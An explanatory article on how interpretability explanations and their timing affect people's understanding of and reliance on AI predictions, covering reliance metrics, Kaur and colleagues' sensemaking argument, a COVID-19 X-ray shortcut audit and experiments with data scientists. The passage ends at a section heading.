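# How Immediate AI Explanations Affect Users' Understanding and Reliance

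## What do explanation tools show, and how is reliance on them measured?

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a scan contains a tumour, or whether a student will drop out. Many such models consist of millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why the model gave a particular output. Interpretability tools are software designed to help people understand this by producing explanations, which in this field means information about why a model gave its output. The tools usually show the explanation on the same screen as the output, at the same time. Developers hope that people who can see the reasons will catch the model's mistakes and otherwise accept its help.

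Researchers disagree about whether people do so. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argued that giving people an explanation before they have had a chance to reflect on the model and its predictions interferes with sensemaking, the process of building a workable account of something surprising or unclear, and leads them to trust the model too much. The claim is hard to test because experimenters have to decide what to show people, when to show it and what to count as success, and they have made these choices differently.

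### The case, the prediction and the explanation

Kaur and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose hospital has bought diagnostic software. The doctor knows the patient's symptoms, age and family history. The software predicts a diagnosis, and an interpretability tool explains that prediction, perhaps with a bar chart of the symptoms that influenced it most.

The explanation describes the software, and only indirectly the patient. If fever tops the chart, the model's output depended heavily on fever. The chart doesn't show whether it should have, whether the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, or whether the model had little training data on similar patients. A chart for one patient is a local explanation. Tools often add a global explanation, which covers the features that usually affect the model's output, and some let the doctor change an input and see how the diagnosis changes.

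### Kinds of explanation

The bar chart is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its influence on the prediction. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate these scores differently. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on all of them and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simpler model only has to match the original model on inputs close to this case, and its weights become the scores. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, classes LIME as a "local surrogate" method for this reason.

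SHAP is based on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. It scores each feature by averaging how much the model's output changes when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others. Suppose a model puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% for the average patient. For one particular patient, the estimate is 50% with only fever filled in, 20% with only age, and 45% with both. Fever adds 20 percentage points if it is added first and 25 if it is added after age, so its score is 22.5. Age subtracts 10 points if it is added first and 5 if it is added after fever, so its score is −7.5. The two scores sum to 15, the difference between the average patient's 30% and this patient's 45%.

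Some models need no such add-on, because a person can read them directly. Researchers call these glass-box models. In a generalised additive model (GAM), the software looks up each feature on its own curve and adds the results:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

A doctor can open the model's curve for age and see where the predicted risk starts to climb. Because the model consists of these curves, they show exactly how it makes predictions. LIME and SHAP explain models too complex to read directly, and they work from the outside, so their explanations may miss some of what the model does.

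For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a feature attribution drawn as a heat map that highlights the regions that most influenced the output. On a chest X-ray, for example, warm colours might cover the lower left lung. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used saliency maps on visual puzzles with a missing panel. Software makes these maps by covering parts of the image and recording how the prediction changes.

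A tool can also explain by comparison. An example-based explanation might show a past patient with similar symptoms, along with that patient's diagnosis. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as that the model would have predicted bronchitis if the temperature had been one degree lower. Kaur and colleagues want both to be used to make the doctor a little less certain, for instance by showing patients with similar inputs and a different diagnosis.

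Some tools give written reasons, which have become more common with language models. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked factual claims against two documents and wrote a few short paragraphs on which parts of the documents counted most towards its verdict. Such explanations are easy to read, but the model generates them as new output, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation behind the verdict.

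That worry applies to every kind of explanation except the glass box. Sun separates three qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, plausible if it seems reasonable to a person, and useful if it helps that person do something, such as make a better decision. For example, a model might recognise pneumonia from a marker that one hospital's X-ray machine prints on its films, while a written explanation gives a sensible description of cloudy lungs. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, and a doctor who believed it would have no reason to look for the marker.

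### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance from trust, although people often say they "trust" an AI when they mean they follow its advice. Reliance is behaviour, in which a person either adheres to a recommendation or overrides it. Trust is a subjective attitude towards the system as a whole, and it develops over time. Either can occur without the other. For example, a clerk who is short of time may well accept advice from a system they distrust.

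*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reported trust in an AI with how often they followed its advice. With the AI's advice, 298 people judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, then filled in a trust questionnaire. Trust scores correlated with the rate of following the AI, but only weakly (r = 0.25), with differences in trust accounting for about 6% of the differences in behaviour. A study that reports only higher trust after an explanation therefore provides little evidence of what people will do.

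Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and each has a simple measure:

overreliance = wrong AI advice that the user follows ÷ all wrong AI advice

underreliance = right AI advice that the user rejects ÷ all right AI advice

Many studies also report the agreement rate, which is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. It counts matches whether or not the AI was right, and it doesn't separate users who switched to the AI's answer from those who already agreed with it. The switch rate solves the second problem. Researchers record the user's own answer first, then measure how often the user switches to the AI's answer when the two differ. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, 73% of final decisions matched the AI's. Participants who had recorded a first answer switched in only 35% of disagreements, so they had reached much of that agreement on their own.

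*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) draws the strict conclusion that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the user's first answer already matched the advice. Taken seriously, this is a complaint against the plain overreliance formula too, since some of the wrong advice that people "follow" is a mistake they would have made alone. One pair of measures avoids the trouble by narrowing the cases. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which come from Schemmer and colleagues:

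relative AI reliance = cases where the user starts wrong, the AI is right and the user ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases where the user starts right, the AI is wrong and the user stays right ÷ all cases where the user starts right and the AI is wrong

A perfect user would score 1 on both. For numerical advice, such as an estimate of a house price, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists another measure, the weight of advice, which is how far people shift their estimate towards the AI's. If someone guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150, the weight of advice is one half.

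Researchers have not settled on terms for reliance, and two percentages both called "overreliance" may not be comparable. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 13 reported overreliance, 8 reported underreliance and 10 used relative AI reliance. Its appendix defines overreliance as the number of right first answers that the user changed to wrong ones, divided by all initial disagreements, which gives a different number from the formula above. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word to mean that a person follows the AI more often than the AI is right.

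### How accuracy can hide a change in reliance

The most common measure is the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 of those 22 experiments reported. An invented example shows a problem with this measure. A user makes 100 yes/no decisions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right one.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
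|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 79 + 3 = 82 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 85% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 96% |

Anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations did nothing. In fact they made the user more compliant. The user gained three correct decisions by rejecting less good advice and lost three by swallowing more bad advice. For a yes/no task the relation is

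accuracy = a × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − overreliance)

where a is the AI's own accuracy. With a at 0.8, a drop of one point in underreliance cancels a rise of four points in overreliance. So the better the AI, the more overreliance a given accuracy figure can conceal. In a hospital that could be a bad bargain, because the human is there largely to catch the cases where the machine fails.

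Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, and 61.8% of that group's decisions were correct. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. That group's accuracy was 66.9%, so the additional information appears to have helped.

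With the fuller display, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, so overreliance rose from about 56% to 65%. The size of that second shift is uncertain, because a test across all four groups in the experiment found a clear difference on right advice but no detectable one on wrong advice. People with the fuller display seem simply to have accepted the AI's advice more often, which raised their scores because the AI was right three times out of four. A participant who accepted every verdict without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, better than the average of any group.

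Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and separate it from the person's ability to tell one situation from another. Even if the AI's advice is good, an explanation that raises only this probability persuades people without helping them tell situations apart.

### When the advice appears

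Experiments also differ in when they show the AI's output, which partly affects which of these measures a researcher can use. In a one-step workflow, the user sees the output together with the case, before forming a judgment. In a two-step workflow, the user records a judgment first, then sees the output and may revise. Other designs show the output only when the user asks for it, or only after a forced wait. Researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing, because each is meant to make people think before they can accept advice.

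Designs with the same label can differ. Warren and colleagues showed the claim, the AI's verdict, its certainty and (for most participants) a written explanation on one screen, but participants had to click to see the underlying documents. Their design was therefore one-step for the advice and on demand for the evidence. Mishra and colleagues made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, but the AI's verdict was already visible, so the delay slowed people down without giving them time to assess the listing before seeing the verdict.

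Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a two-step design, largely because researchers need a first answer to compute a switch rate or either of the relative measures. But asking for that answer may change the behaviour under study. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real workplaces never ask for one. A reliance figure from a two-step experiment may therefore not apply to a clinic that shows the AI's reading from the start.

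Kaur and colleagues' argument faces a further problem. Many two-step experiments withhold both the prediction and the explanation, then reveal them together, so if people do better, either delay could be responsible. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by adding a step. Their 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, could revise after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise again after seeing an explanation, either a heat map or a written one.

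### Understanding a model and deciding well

In that experiment, seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their confidence did not rise (3.66 before and 3.61 after, on a five-point scale). After they saw the explanation, confidence rose to 3.81 while accuracy was 48.8%, no better than with the answer alone. The sample is small, but few other designs isolate the effect of the explanation in this way.

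Neither accuracy nor confidence measures whether the explanations helped these people understand the model. To test that, researchers would need to give people a task such as predicting the model's output on new cases or spotting a feature it wrongly depends on. Many studies instead ask people to rate how well they feel they understand, which is a poor guide to how well they do. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who read written explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 and people who saw heat maps rated theirs at 3.52, a difference too small to establish with that sample. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer.

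The same researchers also found that explanations clearly helped on logic questions from the American law-school admission test. People given a language model's written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people given only the answers and 60% for the AI alone. They were also the best at recovering from the AI's errors. This is probably because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. If so, the explanations were useful as evidence about the question, and would have worked just as well if they had no relation to how the model reached its answers.

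People can make good decisions with a model they do not understand, as the imaginary participant who accepted every car verdict would have done. They can also understand fairly well how a model usually behaves and still miss a case where it fails. Kaur and colleagues made a claim about understanding, but most of the experiments that bear on it measure people's decisions. An unchanged accuracy score therefore does not refute the claim, and a fall in overreliance does not show that people understand the model better.

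## Why might an immediate explanation get in the way of understanding?

Kaur and colleagues based their argument on the work of Karl Weick (1936–2026), the American psychologist who brought sensemaking into the study of organisations. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) defined sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing", repeating a definition he and two colleagues had published in 2005. On this view, people mostly act first and then look for an account of what they did and saw. The account has to be good enough for them to carry on, but it doesn't have to be true.

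Weick gives the example of two F-15 pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, who analysed the incident, saw it more as a failure to make sense of the scene than as a bad decision. A better rule for when to fire on an enemy would not have prevented the deaths, because the pilots believed the helicopters were hostile. Kaur and colleagues worry that AI users could make a similar error by reasoning sensibly from a mistaken understanding of the model.

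### Weick's seven properties

Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking, and Kaur and colleagues turned each into a claim about explanations. People protect their identity, so someone whose post was removed by a social media platform may accept whichever listed reason leaves their self-image intact. People also make sense of things in a social setting, so an explanation that works in one country's clinics may fail in another's. They partly create the situations they interpret, as when police officers patrol a predicted crime hot spot and arrive primed to see crime. They are always in the middle of something, so an interruption and the resulting mood can change what they take from an explanation.

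The argument about timing rests mainly on the remaining three properties: retrospection, extracted cues, and plausibility over accuracy.

Retrospection means understanding comes after the event. In an earlier paper, Weick described an operator in a chemical plant's control room who faces puzzling dials, lights and sounds, and finds out what the problem is by doing something. The operator can look back and sort out what happened only after acting. Kaur and colleagues treat an AI model and its predictions as the experience that the user looks back on. They think looking back makes people consider several readings of an output instead of going with the first that comes to mind.

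Extracted cues are the pieces of information people use to make sense of a whole situation. Suppose a company uses software to score video interviews for a sales job. The software ranks candidate A above candidate B, and its explanation covers both facial expressions and qualifications. The recruiters notice that A smiled and seemed enthusiastic, which sounds right for sales, and hire A, although B is better qualified. The information about B's qualifications was on the screen, but the recruiters had already found a cue that made sense of the ranking.

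Plausibility matters more than accuracy because people usually have to act before they can find out whether they are right. They look for an explanation that fits the facts they have noticed, then carry on with their work. This is often reasonable, but it can also lead them to disregard warnings. Weick cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which the people involved saw anomalies but gradually came to accept them as a normal part of how the shuttle performed.

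### The argument in four steps

Applied to interpretability tools, the argument of Kaur and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. People make sense of a prediction by looking back on it and asking what could have produced it.
2. A ready explanation removes the need to do this.
3. People who have not done it accept the explanation, or a story built around it, as long as it is plausible.
4. A plausible story can be false, so these people miss faults in the model and trust it too much.

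Weick's theory gives some support to the idea that people look back, and considerable support to the idea that they settle for plausible stories. Kaur and colleagues add the claim that a ready explanation stops people from looking back, and the whole argument about timing depends on this claim. They cite earlier studies in which people with access to explanations over-trusted models. Those studies show that over-trust happens, but the explanations could have caused it by being persuasive, regardless of when they appeared.

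Kaur and colleagues ran no experiment, and they describe the seven properties as sources of "research questions and hypotheses". Their examples are short invented scenes based on press reports and research papers, and they acknowledge that other causes could explain what happened in the real cases.

### The radiologist and the heat map

In the vignette for retrospection, a radiologist reads chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The hospital has bought a classifier that gives a prediction and a saliency map. The map highlights parts of the lungs, where a radiologist would expect to find the disease. It also highlights areas that differ only because of how someone took the X-ray, such as the laterality marker, a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side. In the training data, the markers happened to differ between patients with and without COVID-19, so the model learned to use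 them.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that the tool makes the radiologist less likely to spot this, because it supplies the map without first prompting the radiologist to think about what the explanation could be. A radiologist who had already decided that the map should highlight the lower lungs could check it against that expectation. Without one, a radiologist who is shown the map immediately sees colour over the lungs, finds that reasonable and moves on.

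Later, the radiologist does notice that the edges of the image are highlighted, near the shoulders and diaphragm, and thinks the patient may have been coughing and unable to keep still. That would explain the odd pattern and fit the diagnosis, so the radiologist doesn't detect the fault in the model.

This result complicates the claim about timing, because the radiologist stopped, looked closely and thought about the map, and still ended up with a false story. If people prefer plausible stories when making sense of something, a pause before the explanation gives them time to invent their own, which may be no more accurate than the tool's. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight makes this worse, since people who already know an outcome tend to pick the neatest cause for it. For a pause to help, it would have to leave the radiologist with several candidate stories, or with a definite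 expectation that the map could contradict. That may happen, but Weick's theory doesn't guarantee it.

### What the real classifiers had learned

The fault in the vignette is real. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of classifier that other researchers had recently reported as highly accurate, and found that it owed most of its performance to shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have no real bearing on the question (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

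Few COVID-19 X-rays were available in 2020, so researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced a typical combination, with 408 positive X-rays collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, including the style of the lettering on the images, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from.

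To test for this, DeGrave and colleagues tried the models on X-rays from other sources. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUCs were above 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training, but fell to 0.70 or 0.76, depending on the training set, on images from other sources. The models had therefore lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better, and counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease in it didn't help either.

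The researchers then drew saliency maps to find out what the models were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers, arrows, image edges or the diaphragm. Highlighting a marker doesn't prove that it affects the output, so the researchers also edited the images. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. Converted from log odds into probabilities, the model's estimate that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The estimate for the positive patient fell much less, from above 99.99% to just under 99%, so the model must also have relied on other features. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only about four changed the output for the negative image as much as the marker had, and none did for the positive image.

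Tests on outside data can also miss shortcuts that work in more than one hospital. For example, the models could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at new hospitals as well as at old ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could gain accuracy by identifying patients' sex, without detecting any disease.

This confirms that a classifier can have the fault Kaur and colleagues describe, and that a saliency map can show it. No radiologists took part as users, so this gives no evidence about how they would respond. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the researchers worked.

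The audit suggests another reason why the imagined radiologist might miss the shortcut. Janizek told the Allen School that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many images. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of X-rays. The radiologist has only one patient's map. A bright patch over a letter might be a shortcut or a quirk of that image, and the radiologist can't tell which from a single case, even after careful reflection.

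### Anchoring, satisficing and the cost of checking

If immediate explanations do lead people to miss faults, the cause may be that they reflect less, but at least three other mechanisms would produce much the same behaviour.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. If the radiologist sees "COVID-19 positive" before reading the X-ray, that verdict becomes the starting point, and the map only accompanies it. But a radiologist who records a diagnosis first may anchor on that instead and stick to it when the AI is right, which replaces overreliance with underreliance.

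Satisficing is settling for the first answer that seems good enough. It resembles Weick's account of plausibility but does not assume that people make sense of things by looking back. The radiologist stops searching because the map seems good enough, and would stop just as readily if a good-enough explanation came five minutes later. Researchers have since looked for this behaviour directly in an experiment with data scientists.

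The remaining possibility is that people weigh the cost of checking against its benefit. In a simple version, checking is worth the trouble if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that a check will reveal an error, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose that a model is wrong on 5% of cases, that a careful check catches half of its errors, and that each uncaught error costs an hour of later work. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average, and a user who cares only about time should skip any check that takes longer. Overreliance of this kind is a choice, and possibly a sensible one. An explanation can change it by making errors quicker to spot, which lowers c, or by making the model look so competent that the user's estimate of p falls. Vasconcelos and colleagues have tested this account with maze puzzles.

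The four accounts differ in what they predict when a designer changes the explanation:

| Mechanism | If the explanation comes later | If it is harder to read | If it is easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reflection | Helps, provided that the user thinks about the prediction in the meantime | May help, if the difficulty makes the user stop and think | Helps little, because a user with a plausible story sees no reason to check |
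| Anchoring | Helps little while the prediction is on screen; helps more if the prediction also comes later | Little change | Little change |
| Satisficing | Helps only if the user has already found a rival account | Hurts, because the user settles for a familiar fragment or the bare prediction | Helps, because a wrong explanation stops seeming good enough |
| Weighing costs | A wait alone does nothing | Hurts, because checking takes more effort | Helps, and most where checking used to be hard |

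These predictions are inferences from the general form of each account, and a defender could adjust some of them, but they show which experiments would be informative. The best test of lost reflection would show everyone the prediction first, then give half of them the explanation immediately and ask the other half to guess the reasons for the prediction before seeing the explanation. If guessing helped, it would be hard to attribute the benefit to anchoring on the prediction, since both groups would have seen it first. The ordinary two-step workflow is a poorer test because it makes people think about the patient before they see any output, whereas Kaur and colleagues' claim is about reflection on the model and its predictions.

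Another way to distinguish the accounts would be to test an explanation that appears immediately but takes only seconds to verify. If it sharply reduced overreliance, effort would seem to matter more than timing. Higher stakes should also reduce overreliance if people weigh the effort of checking against the possible loss, because higher stakes raise L without changing when the explanation appears.

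More than one of these mechanisms may well operate at once. Within a few seconds, a tired radiologist could anchor on the AI's verdict, accept the map as a good enough explanation, and decide that a closer look is not worth the time.

### When the explanation is the surprise

Weick's own theory also offers a reason to show the explanation early. Weick distinguishes the sensemaking people do while absorbed in a task, which takes little deliberate thought, from the deliberate kind that begins when something interrupts the task. Kaur and colleagues likewise write that sensemaking is most prominent when events are surprising. A radiologist on the fortieth X-ray of the day would find nothing surprising in a pause before the map appears. A bright patch over the letter in the corner, however, might be the first sign all day that the model needs thinking about. Withholding the map would then delay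 the surprise that prompts the radiologist to reflect.

The COVID-19 audit gives this argument some support, since saliency maps helped to expose the shortcuts. But the Allen School says the researchers suspected a problem from the start, because they knew that the scarcity of data on such a new disease might mislead a model. They had also seen performance fall on outside images before they drew the maps. So they reflected first, much as Kaur and colleagues would wish, and then used the maps to find where to look.

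An explanation can surprise users only if they expected something else. Radiologists know from training where COVID-19 tends to appear in the lungs, so they already have an expectation for each image and may not need a pause to form one. A loan officer shown a list of feature scores may have no idea what a sound model would use, so almost any list will look reasonable. If so, early explanations should harm novices more than experts. But expertise doesn't guarantee that people will notice a problem. People who knew the shuttle well came to see the Challenger anomalies as normal, and experts can also think up better excuses for a strange map.

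The effect also depends on what the user can do after the surprise. Gagnon, DeRegt and Lapointe, in *Clarity in Complexity* (2025), also start from sensemaking, but they describe explanation as a loop in which the user interprets what the system provides, responds, and gets a refined explanation back. On this account, an early explanation does little harm as long as the user keeps asking. The framework comes from a review of 114 papers, not an experiment, so it leaves open how often users keep asking. Kaur and colleagues' radiologist finds a satisfactory story at first glance, and so would never ask for more.

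An early map may therefore help with one image and hurt with another, even for the same radiologist. Of the three maps that DeGrave and colleagues chose to illustrate their main findings, one highlighted the lungs as well as the marker, and a radiologist could easily accept it. Another, for a patient with COVID-19, highlighted only the diaphragm. It is hard to explain why a model meant to detect a lung disease would ignore the lungs, so that map might well prompt a closer look. An experiment that averaged over both kinds of image might find no effect of timing, even if early maps misled people on the first kind and alerted them to a problem on the second.

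## What happens when data scientists are handed ready-made explanations?

Data scientists ought to be hard to mislead with an explanation, since they build models for a living and know how data goes wrong. Many interpretability tools are also meant for them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, published two years before *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use charts to look for problems in a model, then surveyed 197 more.

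### Faults that the charts displayed

Each of the 11 data scientists received a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. It contained records from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a ready-to-use interpretability tool. Six people worked with a GAM and five with SHAP scores for a more complex model. The researchers had asked six other data scientists what goes wrong in their daily work, and built six of those problems into the task.

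| Problem | How the researchers included it | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Kept two columns that both recorded education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 |
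| Out-of-date data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked how to improve the model, given 20 people it had misclassified | 8 |

The questions pointed participants to the right place, for instance by asking how age related to income, and the marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing the problem. Even so, participants noticed only about two and a half of the six problems on average. Most caught the last two, which called for general judgement about data. The other four were faults in the data itself, and participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44.

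The age fault shows that someone can see a sign of a problem without recognizing it. Data scientists often fill gaps in a column with its average. The researchers filled missing ages this way only for high earners, so the model learned to associate being exactly 38 with a high income, and its chart for age had a spike at 38. One participant saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

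Another data scientist ran several tests on the data, found that a comparison of averages agreed with SHAP about age, concluded "All's good!" and gave the highest possible confidence rating. Critics of passive users would want this kind of checking, but the comparison was bound to agree with SHAP because it used the same faulty records as the model. The extra thought made this person more confident in a mistake, as it did the imagined radiologist who blamed a strange heat map on the patient coughing.

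Participants often justified their trust with reasons unrelated to the charts' content. One reasoned that a "publicly available tool" must be doing something right. Another didn't fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a reason. A third trusted the tool more because no other software they had used showed them pictures of a model. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

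By contrast, two people largely gave up on the tools. One of them could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and began to wonder whether it was an interpretability tool.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues had no comparison group without a tool, so their sessions can't show that the charts caused people to miss the faults. The four people who noticed something odd about age might have missed it without the spike.

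### Charts with the wrong labels

The survey used the same data and models, but its 197 respondents saw charts and the results of common commands instead of a working notebook. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least influential features appeared to be the most influential. Respondents who read the charts critically should have had trouble with the rearranged ones.

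Respondents who saw explanations that the researchers had tampered with were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated the explanations themselves as no less reasonable than other respondents did. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions about the tool or the model, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all the groups, about two thirds of respondents rated the model as more ready for use than not.

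Some came up with their own reasons for what they saw. One person with a rearranged chart wrote that being white, married, college-educated and employed full-time in the private sector all indicate a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who had a genuine chart, thought the model was right to predict that widowed people earn more, because they are more likely to inherit. But an inheritance might make a widow rich without raising her salary. Both comments fit Weick's claim that people settle for plausible accounts.

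More basically, few respondents knew what the charts measured. Only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis represented on charts of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for charts of the whole model. About half had no idea or got it wrong, often by mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Someone who misreads the axis can't use the chart to check the model, no matter when the chart appears. Clearer charts helped somewhat. People with GAM charts answered more factual questions about them correctly than people with SHAP charts did, and reported less mental effort.

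### An experiment with a comparison group

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners, including data scientists, engineers and researchers, to five conditions. All of them got a notebook with the census data and a trained model, and answered an online survey as they worked.

The control group had no interpretability tool and wrote code for any charts. Two groups had ready-made charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The other two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter the data, compare people and change a person's details to see whether the prediction changed.

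The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people with ready-made charts to satisfice (settle for "good enough"), and so to spend less time and effort and give worse answers. They expected people with interactive tools to spend more time and answer more accurately, because they would have to engage with the tools.

Five multiple-choice questions measured understanding. They asked which feature to remove, which age range was most likely to earn a high income, what the model had predicted for one person, why its prediction for another person was wrong, and what change would flip its prediction for a third. Each question had five options, written to reveal how people had reasoned. For the question about what the model had predicted, the correct answer was a high income, because the features pushing the score up outweighed those pushing it down. A second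 option gave the same prediction for a reason that was also right but easier to reach. The other three options predicted a low income. One was based on the most eye-catching bar in the chart, one on the common assumption that unmarried people earn less, and one on an incorrect sum.

| | No tool | GAM charts | SHAP charts | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 23 |
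| Correct answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Minutes on the questions | 19.7 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Hints used (of 5) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

All four groups with tools did significantly worse than the control group, which had none. The gap was 17 percentage points, although the paper's summary describes it as "17% less accurate". People with tools gave about 28% fewer correct answers than the control group, averaging roughly 2.1 out of five compared with 3.0.

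Data scientists who used GAM charts, which are faithful to their model, did about as well as those who used SHAP scores, which may not be. Unfaithful explanations are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results.

The interactive tools disappointed the researchers. People using them reported more effort and needed more hints than people with static charts, but spent no longer on the questions and answered no better. One user described "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Kaur, Conrad and colleagues conclude that both groups satisficed, or settled for good enough, because the static charts were so easy to take in and the interactive tools were so tiring to use. Both accounts are plausible, but together they are hard to refute because they attribute the same low score to too little effort in one case and too much in the other.

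### Were people satisficing or guessing?

Two of the five options counted as correct on every question, so random guessing would score 40% on average. This figure is calculated from the study's design, and the paper doesn't compare its results with it. Only the control group clearly scored higher than 40%. The four groups with tools scored between 40.9% and 44.2%, but each was too small to show that its score was better than guessing.

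That is awkward for the satisficing account. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues themselves say that satisficers do not choose at random. If so, people with tools should have given up correct answers mainly for wrong ones that looked plausible. The published counts make it possible to check, by separating the plausible answers that were right from those that were wrong:

| | Expected from random picks | No tool (125 answers) | Any tool (470 answers) |
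|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 59.2% | 42.3% |
| Wrong but plausible | 40% | 35.2% | 42.6% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 5.6% | 15.1% |

People with tools chose plausible wrong answers about 7 points more often. But they chose plainly wrong answers about 9.5 points more often, and the account does not explain that larger increase. Their overall pattern of answers is also close to what random picks would produce.

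The groups differ, however. People with GAM charts chose the fully correct option 39 times and a plainly wrong one only 12 times, where random guessing would give 24 of each. Most of their errors were plausible wrong options, as satisficing predicts. The SHAP and What-If groups' answers were spread much as if people had guessed. Satisficing could still explain these answers, because the researchers decided which wrong answers would seem plausible, based partly on their own assumptions about income. Some participants may have settled for an answer that seemed good enough to them but not to the researchers.

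The simplest interpretation is that many people with tools barely tried. They spent less than a minute per question on average, and everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of performance. The earlier rule about weighing effort against reward applies, because checking an answer took effort and being right earned nothing extra. But the control group was offered the same gift card and still put in the work. Not having a ready-made chart seems to have kept them engaged. This difference between the groups is the experiment's best evidence for the claim that ready-made explanations discourage thought.

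Dropout could also explain the gap. The control task was the hardest, so the people who cared least may have quit before finishing, leaving a more diligent group. The five groups ended up almost equal in size, so there is no sign of this, but ruling it out would require knowing how many people started in each.

### What the control group did with its time

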